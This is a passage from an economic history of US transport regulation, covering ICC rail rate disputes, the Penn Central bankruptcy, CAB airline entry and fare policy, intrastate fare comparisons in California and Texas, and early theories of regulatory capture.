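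Barge operators and others protested, and the Commission suspended the new rates for the seven months the law allowed. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not extend the suspension. The Commission then ruled that the rates should be about 16 percent higher. A federal court set that order aside, and in January 1965 the Supreme Court agreed that the Commission had to reconsider. The Commission accepted the railroad's rates later that year. It took the Southern four years to get full approval for a price cut based on a better freight car.

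The Ingot Molds case had the opposite outcome. Ingot molds are heavy iron containers for casting steel. A combined barge and truck service carried them from Neville Island, Pennsylvania, to Steelton, Kentucky, for $5.11 a ton. In 1963 the Pennsylvania Railroad and the Louisville and Nashville cut their joint rate from $11.86 to $5.11 to compete.

The dispute was over how to measure cost. According to Benson, carrying an extra ton by rail would cost the railroads about $4.69. Including a share of the cost of building and maintaining the track raised the figure to $7.59, which is called the fully distributed cost. The barge and truck route had a fully distributed cost of $5.19, but only because the government had built the highways and improved the rivers, so most of that expense did not appear in the carriers' accounts.

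A rate of $5.11 would have earned the railroads 42 cents a ton towards track they had to maintain anyway. The Commission rejected the rate, ruling that the barge and truck route had the inherent advantage because its fully distributed cost was lower. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1968.

The Commission had some reason for caution. If railroads priced every competitive shipment just above the cost of carrying it, other shippers, perhaps those with no alternative to rail, would have to pay for most of the track. But the remedy for that was to limit what captive shippers paid, and turning away traffic that contributed 42 cents a ton increased their share of the track's cost. A railroad might also undercut a barge line until it closed and then raise its rates, though this was less likely on a public river, where another barge operator could start up.

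### The rail bankruptcies

In February 1968 the Pennsylvania Railroad merged with its old rival, the New York Central, to form Penn Central. The new company's bankruptcy on 21 June 1970 was the largest corporate failure in American history up to that time. Several other northeastern railroads failed between 1967 and 1972, including the Lehigh Valley, the Reading and the Erie Lackawanna.

The Commission had contributed by making it harder for railroads to win back freight. The railroads' share of intercity traffic fell from 73.9 percent in 1932 to 43.0 percent in 1963, according to Morgan's figures, though better roads and trucks explain much of the decline. The Commission also required Penn Central to take over the New Haven, a bankrupt railroad that lost a lot of money carrying passengers.

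Critics also say that regulators made railroads keep running lines and trains that lost money. State commissions certainly did this with passenger trains, delaying or blocking the end of many hopeless services until Congress gave the ICC the final say in 1958. The charge is weaker against the ICC. Nelson, who was generally critical of the Commission, wrote that it usually let railroads abandon lines that were unlikely to make money again. But most of these were marginal lines, and each needed its own application, which local shippers and towns could oppose. The northeastern railroads had far more track than their traffic could support, and closing it branch by branch was slow.

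The ICC cannot have been the main reason Penn Central failed when it did, because the Southern Railway was subject to the same Commission and stayed profitable. Regulation weakened railroads everywhere, but those in the Northeast were least able to withstand it because they had shorter hauls, on which trucks competed best, along with heavy passenger losses and customers in declining industries. Penn Central's managers also handled the merger so badly that the two companies' computer systems could not work together.

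### Which industry had captured the Commission?

The railroads helped bring about the regulation of trucks, then lost much of their traffic to trucks under the agency they had wanted in charge. Benson argues that the railroads did not foresee how truckers would come to influence the Commission. If so, the railroads' bankruptcies are not evidence against capture, because one regulated industry can capture an agency at another's expense.

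The case against the Commission is strong in trucking. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public interest would be freight service at the lowest cost consistent with safety. The Commission acted against that interest by refusing to consider lower rates when deciding whether to admit new carriers, and by disapproving most of the rate cuts it suspended. Established carriers pushed for this, filing thousands of protests a year.

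Their influence on the outcome is harder to establish, though the evidence is better than usual. Econlib describes new or expanded authority between 1940 and 1980 as almost impossible to get unless nobody opposed the application. This alone doesn't settle the question, because protests might have been concentrated on the weakest applications. The Commission's treatment of barges and ships is more revealing. Nelson points out that the entry rules for water carriers were substantially the same as those for trucks, yet the Commission was far more generous with water carriers' certificates, so the wording of the law did not force it to be so strict with truckers. Michael Corcoran, a former ICC examiner who admired the agency, recalled that the courts had generally found its reading of the Act too narrow.

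Capture by truckers explains only part of the Commission's decisions. In the Big John and Ingot Molds cases it was also protecting barge lines, and its regulation of trucking had at first protected railroads. GAO found that the Commission had long believed regulated carriers deserved protection in return for serving the public. Commissioners who held that belief would have favoured whichever carrier already had the traffic, even if its industry had little influence over them. This policy suited regulated truckers, who had a growing business to defend, much better than railroads trying to win freight back. By 1965 the railroads were asking for less regulation.

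## Airlines under the CAB, 1938–1975

The first American airlines mostly carried mail. A 1925 law let private firms bid for Post Office contracts, and later amendments allowed the Post Office to pay them more than it expected to earn from air postage (Borenstein and Rose 2007, *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*). The subsidy helped airlines start carrying passengers.

In 1934, after a Senate investigation into how the Post Office had awarded airmail contracts, President Roosevelt cancelled all of them. The Army then flew the mail and lost twelve lives in eleven weeks, according to TIME's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* (1938). The airlines got the mail back under the ICC's supervision, but on one-year contracts that made it hard to plan.

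Airlines without mail contracts were still unregulated, and they competed for passengers by cutting fares. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Federal Aviation Commission recommended in 1935 regulating the whole industry much as the ICC regulated railroads. The Federal Aviation Commission's report called it "a piece of folly" to let half a dozen airlines barely survive where traffic could support only one good service.

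### Who wanted the 1938 Act

The airlines wanted regulation too. Michael Levine, a former CAB lawyer who favoured deregulation, writes in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (1976) that Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act largely at the industry's request, to protect existing airlines from newcomers. In a lecture that year, *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, he said that a lawyer for the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, had drafted the legislation.

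This is better evidence of industry influence than anything Kolko found for the railroads in 1887, but it doesn't show that the airlines got the law by themselves. The Roosevelt administration wanted control of aviation close to the White House because aviation was important to national defence, while Senator Pat McCarran wanted the ICC to have control. A government commission had also recommended controls three years before the law.

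Officials who regulated fares became more concerned with ensuring that airlines earned enough. Borenstein and Rose note that the 1934 air-mail law focused on maximum rates and excess profits, whereas the 1938 Act also gave the Board power over minimum fares.

### One agency to promote and regulate

Congress listed six aims that the Board had to treat as being in the public interest:

- an air transport system suited to commerce, the Postal Service and national defence
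- regulation that preserved the advantages of flying, made it as safe as possible, fostered "sound economic conditions" and improved coordination between airlines
- adequate and efficient service at reasonable charges, without unjust discrimination or "destructive competitive practices"
- competition to the extent necessary for the system's sound development
- regulation that best promoted the growth and safety of air commerce
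- the "encouragement and development of civil aeronautics"

The Board was therefore responsible for the industry's growth as well as its conduct, and could easily see an airline's losses as its own failure. The rules on mail pay strengthened that tendency. The Board set each airline's rate partly by how much the airline needed beyond its other revenue. If a newcomer took passengers from a subsidised airline, the Board might have to raise that airline's mail pay, so keeping the newcomer out could save public money as well as protect the established airline.

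### Who got in

The Board never admitted a new trunk airline. Sixteen trunk airlines received grandfathered certificates, and mergers had reduced them to eleven by 1974, according to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977). The trunk airlines' domestic traffic grew about 280-fold, from 430 million passenger-miles in 1939 to 121 billion in 1974.

The Board sometimes let trunk airlines expand onto each other's routes, but they had to show that this would not harm the airline already there. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 busiest routes, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57. The Board also gave profitable new routes to financially weak airlines, which helped keep them in business but meant the cheapest operator did not necessarily get the route.

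After the Second World War, veterans who had learned to fly in the military started their own airlines. The Board barred these "large irregular carriers" from flying on a fixed schedule or presenting themselves to the public as regular airlines, so they could offer little to travellers who had to arrive by a particular time.

World Airways, one of the later non-scheduled airlines, applied in 1966 to fly across the country for $79. According to Levine, the Board gave the application low priority because other airlines already served the market, then dismissed it under a rule that applications lapsed if the Board didn't hear them within three years. World applied again at $89, when the regular fare was $174. Levine had calculated that the original service could earn 30 to 40 percent on World's investment with two-thirds to three-quarters of the seats full. World might not have filled that many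 seats if the trunk airlines had matched its fare, but the Board could have examined that question at a hearing.

The Board was more welcoming to local-service airlines, which connected smaller towns to the trunk network. It began admitting them during and just after the war, mostly on routes where they would not compete with trunk airlines. They needed subsidies, and by the mid-1960s political pressure to reduce these had led the Board to let them fly some busier routes. In 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of domestic traffic.

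In the early 1970s the Board stopped considering most applications for new routes, even from established airlines. This policy, which it never formally announced, became known as the route moratorium. The airlines had too many seats. According to GAO, domestic capacity grew by 6 percent between 1969 and 1971 while traffic grew by about 1 percent. The Board could not order airlines to fly less, but in 1971 it approved an agreement by American, TWA and United to cut flights on several transcontinental routes. Travellers had fewer flights to choose from and did not get lower fares in return.

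### How the Board set fares

For most of its history the Board had no formal standard for deciding whether a fare was reasonable. It approved most general fare increases that airlines proposed, and it used mail payments and new routes to bring their profits closer to what it thought they should earn. It usually rejected discounts, either because they would hurt competitors or because they favoured some passengers over others. An airline with older, slower aircraft could not charge less than a competitor with new ones.

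The Board's first general inquiry into fares opened in May 1956 and ended in November 1960, according to Judge Fahy's opinion in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc.* By 1965 the Board considered a 10.5 percent return on investment fair. TIME reported that year that the Board had granted seven fare increases since 1958, including a surcharge for jets based on the mistaken belief that they would cost more to run than propeller aircraft. But when the airlines asked for another 50 cents on each first-class ticket, the Board refused and told them they could afford to cut fares. Their combined profits had risen from $10.7 million in 1963 to $136.5 million in 1964, and Congress was pressing for action.

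Four years later the Board was much more accommodating. In August 1969, while the airlines had fare increases pending, the Board's members held a closed meeting with airline officials. Representative John Moss of California asked to attend, and the Board turned him down. In September it suspended the proposed increases but said it would accept fares of $9 plus 6 cents a mile for the first 500 miles, with lower per-mile rates for each further block of distance. A 1,000-mile coach ticket would cost $67. The Board had adapted this formula from one American Airlines proposed, and expected it to raise the industry's revenue by about 6 percent. The airlines promptly filed matching fares.

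Moss and about thirty other members of Congress sued. The Board argued that it had only explained why it was suspending the first set of fares, and that the airlines had chosen the new ones themselves. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Moss v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1970). It held that the Board had in effect set the fares without the public notice and hearing the Act required, and that its procedure "fences the public out of the rate-making process".

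The Board used an airline's formula after meeting airlines in private, which is unusually direct evidence of access and influence. It does not prove that the meeting produced the decision, since costs were rising quickly and the Board changed American's proposal so that it measured distance between airports instead of city centres.

### Why high fares did not bring high profits

The airlines earned little profit from this protection. As a group, the trunk airlines lost $35 million in 1961 and earned only $8 million in 1962. The main reason was that the Board controlled fares but not the number of flights.

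Suppose a flight has 100 seats and costs $4,000 to operate, including an ordinary return on the aircraft. At a fare of $80, it breaks even with 50 passengers, a load factor of 50 percent. With 70 passengers, a fare of about $57 covers the same cost, so the higher fare pays for 20 more empty seats.

Competition explains why airlines would fly those empty seats. Imagine that two airlines each run five such flights a day at $80, with 70 passengers on every flight. Each makes a surplus of $8,000 a day above its costs. One adds a sixth flight. Travellers tend to first call the airline with the most departures, so its share of the 700 passengers rises to, say, 59 percent. It carries 413 people and its surplus rises to $9,040, while its competitor's falls to $2,960. The competitor adds a flight to win its passengers back. If they keep matching each other until both run seven flights, every aircraft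 is half full and neither airline has a surplus.

If only one airline cuts flights, it will lose passengers to the other. Neither airline can offer a $57 ticket on a fuller aircraft without the Board's permission.

Raising fares made matters worse. At $100, the same flight breaks even with only 40 passengers, so airlines can afford still more departures. According to Levine, the Board set fares high enough to protect the less efficient airlines, and the efficient ones spent the extra money on more flights and roomier cabins. The less efficient airlines had to match them, lost money and asked for another increase. This could continue until fares were so high that raising them further would drive away too many passengers to increase revenue.

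By the early 1970s, trunk load factors had fallen below 50 percent for the first time under the CAB. In California, where airlines flying only within the state were free to compete on price, load factors had averaged more than 71 percent in 1960–65. The trunk figures understate the unused space because regulated airlines installed fewer seats. Levine estimated that the reported trunk load factor of 53 percent for the year to August 1975 would have been 39 percent with the seating he expected in an unregulated market.

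The competition affected which aircraft airlines bought and how long they kept them. With fares fixed, airlines bought the DC-7 because it could fly coast to coast without stopping, even though it cost 10 to 20 percent more to operate than the DC-6B. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that filling a quarter more of the seats and keeping aircraft for 17.5 years instead of 14 would save about $315 million a year in replacement costs. He called the calculation rough, and it left out savings on fuel and crews. Jordan also thought that regulation made airlines' networks too complicated to run efficiently and helped suppliers get higher prices and employees get higher pay.

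### The Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation

From 1970 to 1974 the Board conducted its second general inquiry into fares, the Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation. The inquiry produced a formula based on industry costs, with a 12 percent return on investment and a target load factor of 55 percent.

The Board set the load-factor target to stop airlines from passing the cost of empty seats on to passengers. For the $4,000 flight, it would allow a fare of about $73, the cost divided among 55 passengers. An airline that flew with only 45 passengers would need about $89 from each to break even, but the Board would still base the fare on 55. Airlines could therefore no longer justify a fare increase by adding flights.

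The new standard did not let an efficient airline undercut the others, and the Board continued to oppose many discounts. Douglas and Miller (1974), in *The CAB's Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation*, thought the standard might mark a more enlightened policy but doubted that it would last. They had been expert witnesses for the Department of Transportation in the inquiry.

In a book published the same year, George Douglas and James Miller examined whether the extra flights gave passengers good value. Some spare capacity is worth paying for, because frequent departures save time and a half-empty aircraft is more likely to have a seat for someone who books late. Borenstein and Rose report that Douglas and Miller compared actual load factors with the levels that would best balance these benefits against cost, using reasonable estimates of the value of passengers' time. Load factors were too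 low on all but relatively short routes with a single airline, and they fell as distance and the number of competitors increased.

Douglas and Miller concluded that the fares the Board set mainly determined airlines' spare capacity and quality of service, and did little to control profits. An extra flight mostly drew passengers from competitors instead of increasing the number of people who flew.

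Their verdict on value depends on what an hour is worth to a traveller, which varies. A business passenger might have been happy to pay for an extra departure, but many holidaymakers were willing to give up convenience for a lower fare. Levine pointed out that people joined bird-watching societies to get cheap charter flights to Europe, even if they had to land in Glasgow when they wanted to go to London. Most domestic travellers had no similar choice under the Board's fares.

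### How well the Board's defence explains the record

The Board sometimes used profitable routes to reward airlines for serving less profitable ones, and supporters of regulation said that profits from busy routes paid for flights to small cities. But airlines competed by adding flights, which used up much of the money meant to support those services. Levine also doubted that many trunk routes depended on this support. American Airlines had claimed to lose money between Boston, New York and Washington, yet it ran many flights a day there and never asked to leave. Local-service airlines provided flights that the market might not have supported, but they received direct subsidies, which did not require closing the trunk routes to newcomers.

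The argument from stability is stronger, at least for the airlines and their lenders. Earnings still swung widely, but the Board helped weak airlines with fares and routes. If that failed, it let them merge with stronger ones. According to Levine, lenders relied on this protection and let airlines carry more debt than they otherwise could have. Passengers benefited from continuous service, but they also paid to keep inefficient firms going.

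Growth is the weakest part of the defence. Traffic rose greatly under the CAB, and average fares fell after inflation in the decade before deregulation, but faster and cheaper aircraft would have contributed to both under almost any system. Growth also undermined the original case for limiting entry. In 1935 officials worried about six airlines sharing traffic that could support only one. That concern could hardly justify refusing every new trunk airline once there was hundreds of times as much traffic.

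The wording of the statute explains more. Congress told the Board to promote the industry and consider each airline's need for revenue, and barred it from limiting flights. Congress was therefore partly responsible for the combination of high fares and half-empty aircraft. But the Act also required the Board to consider the public's need for service at the lowest cost, and nothing in it required the Board to leave World's application unheard or meet airlines in private about fares. By 1977 the Board had concluded that this form of regulation no longer served the public. GAO reported that the Board also believed it could allow more competition under the existing law, but wanted Congress to authorise any fundamental change.

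## Cheaper flights inside California and Texas, 1949–1977

An airline that flew solely within California or Texas did not need the CAB's approval for its routes or fares. It still had to meet federal safety standards, and it could buy the same aircraft as the trunk airlines. Economists could therefore compare fares on similar routes inside and outside the Board's control. Only a few states allowed this comparison, because most did not have large cities far enough apart for people to fly between them.

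### Los Angeles to San Francisco

In 1949 an intrastate carrier began selling coach seats between Los Angeles and San Francisco, about 350 miles apart, for $9.99. *The Advantages of Free Market Conditions over Economic Regulation* (Jefferson, 1974) reports that other small airlines, including Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), followed that year, and that the trunk airlines United and Western started coach services in 1950. By 1956 PSA was the main intrastate carrier. It charged $9.99 until 1958 and $13.50 in 1961, when the trunk airlines charged about $3 more for coach seats on propeller aircraft.

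California did not limit entry until 1965, but airlines needed the state's permission to raise fares. In 1961 United, Western, TWA and American asked the state to let them raise jet coach fares to 75 percent of first class, as the CAB had just allowed on interstate routes. The Los Angeles–San Francisco fare would rise from $18.45 to $22.95. The airlines wanted the increase partly because it might slow the shift of passengers from first class to coach.

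The California Public Utilities Commission agreed in March 1962, although United's own figures showed a profit on its jet coach service within the state. The commission thought the airlines' California operations as a whole were probably losing money. One commissioner dissented, saying Californians would be subsidising flights elsewhere in the country.

More carriers entered in 1962 and 1963, using aircraft bought cheaply from airlines that were switching to jets. Time reported that by the end of 1964, United and TWA had cut their jet coach fares from $23.70 to $14.50, and Western was selling seats on old propeller aircraft for $11.43. PSA carried half the passengers on the route with a fleet of six turboprops. Western complained to the CAB about the fare cuts.

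This is better evidence than a comparison of two different routes, because the cities, the distance and the weather were the same throughout. The state had allowed the trunk airlines to charge nearly $24, and within three years competition had cut their fare by more than a third. Strict state regulation therefore does not explain the low fares on this route.

### Southwest Airlines

In February 1968 the Texas Aeronautics Commission gave the company that became Southwest Airlines permission to fly between Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Braniff, Trans-Texas and Continental, which held CAB certificates, sued to stop it. They won in the lower courts, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled for Southwest in 1970 and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Their last attempt to get an injunction failed in June 1971, and Southwest began flying on 18 June. The established airlines had delayed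 a competitor for more than three years without any help from the CAB.

Southwest charged $20 at first and later $26. In January 1973 it cut its Dallas–San Antonio fare to $13 because too few people were flying the route. Braniff responded by charging $13 between Dallas and Houston, which was Southwest's most important route. Southwest then let its Houston passengers either pay $13 or pay $26 and get a free bottle of liquor. Many business travellers, whose employers were paying for the ticket, chose the $26 fare. Southwest made its first annual profit that year.

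Fares from a price war are weak evidence of what a flight costs to operate, since Braniff could cover losses in Texas with revenue from its other routes. Southwest's regular fare is more informative. In 1973 it was $26 between Dallas and Houston, the same as the fare between New York and Washington, a route of about the same length. Southwest's price advantage then came from its discounts, but the advantage grew as CAB fares rose and Southwest's regular fare did not.

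Lamar Muse, Southwest's president, thought it made no sense to enter a route at the fare other airlines already charged, because the newcomer would only split the existing passengers with them. He said Southwest had expanded its markets by persuading people to fly instead of drive.

### What the fare comparisons found

Levine first drew attention to California in a 1965 article in the Yale Law Journal. The cheapest fare between Boston and Washington was then $24.65. PSA charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a trip only 59 miles shorter, and used similar turboprop aircraft. Levine argued that California showed how an airline market could work without the CAB.

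Politicians later made the same kind of comparison. *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977) records a forum at which Senator Edward Kennedy, three airline presidents and a former CAB chairman debated the evidence. The table combines some of Kennedy's figures with figures Levine gave in 1976.

| Year | Flight within one state | Intrastate fare | CAB fare | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
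| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco, about 350 miles | $22.50 | $51 for Boston–Washington, about 400 miles | Levine |
| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio, about 250 miles | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends | $37 for the same route | Levine |
| 1977 | San Diego–San Francisco, 456 miles | $32 | $56 for Boston–Washington, about 400 miles | Kennedy and colleagues |
| 1977 | Miami–Orlando | $18 | $36 for the same route | Kennedy and colleagues |

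William Jordan's 1970 book, *Airline Regulation in America*, compared California routes with routes in the Northeast. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), he concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the CAB. In 1975 Jordan wrote that the Board had let airlines charge "as much as 50 to 100 per cent" more than they could have without regulation. The two estimates are closer than they look because they are percentages of different fares. If a $100 fare would have been $53 without the CAB, the $47 difference is 47 percent of the actual fare and 89 percent of the unregulated one.

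Jordan also studied how the intrastate carriers could charge so little. They usually fitted 5 to 10 percent more seats than the trunk airlines did in all-coach aircraft of the same type. From 1954 to 1965 they filled 71.2 percent of their seats, while the trunk airlines filled 59.1 percent of their coach seats.

PSA's employees were also more productive. In 1965 it flew 804,000 passenger-miles per employee, compared with an average of 333,000 for the trunk airlines and 431,000 for Western, one of the more productive trunks. These figures overstate PSA's advantage because the trunk airlines also employed people to handle cargo. After adjusting for such differences, Jordan estimated that PSA's output per employee was about twice the trunk average and almost 60 percent above Western's. He thought simpler operations explained much of the gap. Before 1965 PSA never served more than five airports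 at once, and intrastate carriers generally flew one type of aircraft with one class of service.

### Estimating fares on other routes

Direct comparisons covered only a few routes. Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, built a cost model in *Airline Regulation and Market Performance* (1972) to estimate what passengers would have paid on 30 major interstate routes without CAB control.

The model began with the trunk airlines' costs and adjusted them to reflect more efficient operation. Keeler assumed that airlines would:

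- fill 60 percent of their seats
- use all-coach cabins with seats packed about as densely as PSA's
- fly each aircraft as many hours a year as the trunk airlines did in 1968
- choose an efficient aircraft for each distance, such as a 158-seat Boeing 727 for trips of 350 to 900 miles
- earn a 12 percent return on capital before tax

He then estimated the fare that would cover each flight's cost, including that return. Actual fares in 1968 were 20 to 95 percent higher than these estimates, and the gap tended to grow with distance. A rough update for 1972 put the gap at 48 to 84 percent.

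Keeler tested the model on California's intrastate routes, and it predicted their fares quite accurately. However, there were few routes to test, and the test was not fully independent because some of his assumptions came from PSA. The result supports his cost calculations for short flights in California, but it can't show that airlines elsewhere would have filled as many seats.

A Senate subcommittee studying airline regulation asked GAO to check Keeler's work. GAO reproduced his results from his data and then changed several parts of the method. It added first-class seats, wide-bodied aircraft and more galleys, and replaced much of Keeler's cost model with the CAB's. It used average fares after discounts instead of published ones. It also added less busy routes, using a sample of 48 to represent the whole country.

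GAO's 1977 report found that actual fares were 52 percent above its estimates in 1969 and 22 percent above them in 1974. At the estimated fares, passengers would have saved between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion a year. If lower fares had also attracted new travellers, the total benefit would have been $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion. GAO partly attributed the narrower gap to the Board's stricter fare standards.

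The results depended heavily on how many seats airlines would install. With the trunk airlines' actual seating, the annual savings fell to between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion, and in one year actual fares were only 6 percent above the estimate. Passengers on regulated airlines were therefore paying partly for more room, which some of them presumably valued.

The savings also depended on the load factor, the share of seats filled. They would have been $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion if airlines had filled no more seats than they actually did, and $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion if they had matched the 72 percent that PSA filled in the early 1960s.

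The CAB and the economist George Douglas also thought the pre-tax return GAO had assumed, 10.5 percent, was too low for a risky industry. Raising it to 18 percent, as Douglas suggested, reduced the estimated savings to between $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion. Changing the assumed number of hours that aircraft flew made little difference.

GAO changed its assumptions one at a time, and no single change eliminated the savings. But its ranges do not show what would happen if several assumptions were too optimistic at once.

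The CAB's cost formulas, however, made the savings estimate too low. They overstated costs on short routes, where they sometimes produced fares higher than those PSA was charging at a profit. GAO thought a better model would have added $325 million to $925 million to the annual savings.

The gap also varied greatly with distance. In 1969 the average coach fare from New York to Los Angeles was 67 percent above GAO's estimate, while the Boston–New York fare was 6 percent above and the Cleveland–Detroit fare was 10 percent below. Long-distance passengers therefore seem to have paid the most for regulation. The exact figures for short routes are doubtful because of the problem with the formulas.

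George Eads, another economist who reviewed the work, objected that GAO had treated each route separately, when an airline might sensibly run a half-empty flight because it brings passengers to its other flights. GAO agreed that readers should take its figures as an indication of scale, not an exact prediction.

### Other explanations for the low fares

The intrastate carriers' advantage over the trunk airlines came mainly from extra seats, fuller flights and more productive staff, which California's mild weather does little to explain. The weather might have made flying cheaper by causing fewer delays than in the Northeast. But if that were the main reason for the low fares, the intrastate carriers would have flown each aircraft many more hours a day than the trunk airlines did, and Jordan found that the hours were about the same.

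Heavy traffic is a more serious alternative, since aircraft are easier to fill on busy routes, but it probably does not explain California's low fares. Los Angeles–San Francisco was the busiest air route in the world, with 1.8 million passengers in 1963, and New York–Boston was the second busiest, with about a quarter of a million fewer. Yet New York–Boston fares were 12.8 cents a mile in 1973, compared with 4.85 cents on the California route in 1974. Shorter flights cost more per mile, and New York–Boston is a little over half as long, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

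The trunk airlines also flew the busy California routes, but the intrastate carriers' flights were fuller. Jordan attributed this to scheduling that matched departures more closely to changes in demand. Low fares also created some of the heavy traffic. Studies of PSA and Southwest that GAO reviewed implied that a 1 percent fare cut increased travel by 1.3 to nearly 4 percent.

The objection is stronger for routes with few passengers. Keeler himself doubted that airlines could fill 60 percent of their seats on them, so the California evidence cannot show how much fares would have fallen for people in small towns.

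Connections also added to a trunk airline's costs, because it had to transfer passengers and bags between flights and run a much larger reservation system. In 1961 all ten of TWA's daily jet flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco started or ended outside California. Some of the fare difference therefore paid for a service that PSA did not offer. People changing planes benefited from that service, but a passenger travelling only from Boston to Washington had to pay for it too.

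Edwin Colodny, president of the local-service airline Allegheny, told Kennedy and colleagues that profits from busy routes supported less busy ones, so ending regulation would raise many fares. Kennedy replied that Senate investigators had examined several airlines' books and found no significant subsidy between routes. Albert Casey of American Airlines pointed out that the intrastate carriers served no food, but he estimated that meals cost only about $4 a passenger. The fares Kennedy had cited for San Diego–San Francisco and Boston–Washington differed by $24. Kennedy also said that lower wages did not explain the gap, because the intrastate carriers' pilots and mechanics belonged to the same national unions and earned the same pay.

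Cheap second-hand aircraft helped the early intrastate carriers. Because CAB regulation kept the trunk airlines from competing freely on price, they competed by offering newer aircraft and sold their old ones early, which lowered the intrastate carriers' costs. If every airline had been free to compete on price, fewer cheap used aircraft would have been available. This advantage mattered less by the mid-1960s. PSA had begun flying the Lockheed Electra within eleven months of the first trunk airline, and it introduced the Boeing 727 fifteen months after that aircraft entered service.

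The main California route had frequent flights as well as low fares. In late 1964 airlines were running 1,105 nonstop flights a week between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and PSA had built its lead partly by offering the most frequent service. GAO expected some less busy routes to lose flights and more passengers to find the flight they wanted full. Neither Keeler nor GAO subtracted anything for this inconvenience, so their figures overstate how much better off travellers would have been.

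### The part played by state regulators

None of these markets was completely free of economic regulation. In 1965 California gave its utilities commission control over which airlines could enter the market, so Jordan treated that year as the last one he could use in his comparison. The California fares that Levine and Kennedy quoted in the 1970s came from airlines that needed the state's approval for both routes and fares. Those fares show that prices could be much lower under a regulator other than the CAB, but not what would have happened without a regulator.

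Texas had different rules. The state licensed airlines but left their fares to competition, according to Judge Wilkey (1978) in *California v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, a case about what interstate airlines could charge inside the two states.

The dispute arose because people on the same aircraft paid different fares. A passenger flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco as part of a longer interstate trip had to pay the CAB fare, while someone making only the local trip paid the lower state fare. Travellers who knew this bought a separate ticket for the local leg.

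In 1976 the Board ruled that this was unjust discrimination. It ordered interstate airlines to charge its national fares within California and Texas, except where they needed to match an intrastate competitor. The court upheld the order in 1978, relying on a 1914 Supreme Court ruling that had let the ICC override railroad rates set by Texas.

On routes with an intrastate competitor, the interstate airlines had all filed the lower fare. But on some California routes, which only interstate airlines served, passengers would now have to pay the CAB's higher fares. The state commission, rather than competition, had been holding fares down on those routes, so they are much weaker evidence of what open entry would do than the Los Angeles–San Francisco route before 1965.

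Fares between Los Angeles and San Francisco stayed low after California closed the market to new airlines. PSA's $16.50 fare in 1974 was the lowest per mile in the world, according to Jefferson. But in 1970 PSA had tried to buy Air California, another intrastate carrier, in the first such takeover attempt in the state. Before 1965 PSA would have gained less from buying a competitor, because a new airline could have replaced the one it bought.

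## The theory that industries acquire their regulators, 1952–1976

Comparisons with California and Texas suggested that the CAB made flying expensive, but they did not explain why a public agency would do that for decades. In the 1950s, political scientists had begun to answer the same question about the ICC. Between 1962 and 1976, economists at the University of Chicago developed a more general theory of who benefits from regulation and why.

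### How the ICC changed supporters

In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that an agency stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. (Marasmus is a medical term for wasting away.) Until the First World War, farmers and shippers supported the Commission and railroads opposed it. By 1920 the worst discrimination had ended, so shippers paid less attention, and farmers were losing political weight as people moved to cities. Huntington thought the Commission then turned to the railroads for support.

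The railroads defended the ICC in Congress. In 1950 the President proposed nearly identical plans to give the chairmen of several regulatory commissions more authority. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Five days later it let the plans for two other commissions stand. Huntington overstated this contrast, because the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, though with barely enough votes.

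Huntington measured what the railroads got in return by comparing freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913. From 1924 to 1929, rates stood at about 165 and prices at about 140. By 1932, prices had dropped more than 30 percent from 1929, while rates had risen slightly. In 1945, rates stood at 173.8 and prices at 151.6.

This gap is weak evidence of favouritism. Around 1913 the Commission was refusing the railroads' requests for higher rates, so the comparison starts from a low point. A railroad's debts also do not shrink when wholesale prices fall, and the industry lost money in the Depression.

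Huntington had better evidence from the Commission's treatment of other carriers. When the Commission recommended regulating trucks in 1932, it acknowledged that the demand came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum charges, and that shippers were hardly asking for protection. Barge lines that complained in the mid-1930s about their rates relative to the railroads' waited until July 1948 for a decision. Between 1935 and 1948 the Justice Department brought eleven major antitrust cases against carriers the ICC regulated, and only one began with information from the ICC.

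Huntington believed this alliance was ruining the agency by turning truckers, barge lines, farmers and other government departments against it. He proposed moving the agency's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce and defended the idea in *The ICC Re-Examined* (1953). But the Commission survived another four decades, and by the time of the Big John and Ingot Molds cases it was protecting barge lines too.

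Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, proposed a general pattern in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). After a long campaign for reform, a new commission energetically takes on a better-organised industry. Once the public loses interest, the commission becomes cautious and comes to see problems as the industry does. In old age it mostly protects the industry. This life cycle fits the ICC better than the CAB, which did not begin by challenging the airlines because Congress had told it to promote them. The theory also does not fully explain why the industry keeps winning.

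### Did regulation lower electricity prices?

Economists in the early 1960s mostly assumed that regulators kept monopolies from overcharging. Sam Peltzman, a student and later a colleague of Stigler's, wrote in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that nobody had checked this with data until Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electricity regulation in 1962.

About a third of the states had not regulated electricity companies by 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in states with and without regulation. They allowed for income, urbanisation, the price of fuel and the share of power from cheap hydroelectric plants. Prices in the two groups differed by less than 5 percent, and the difference was statistically weak. They suggested that customers and investors could go elsewhere too easily for a regulator to have much effect.

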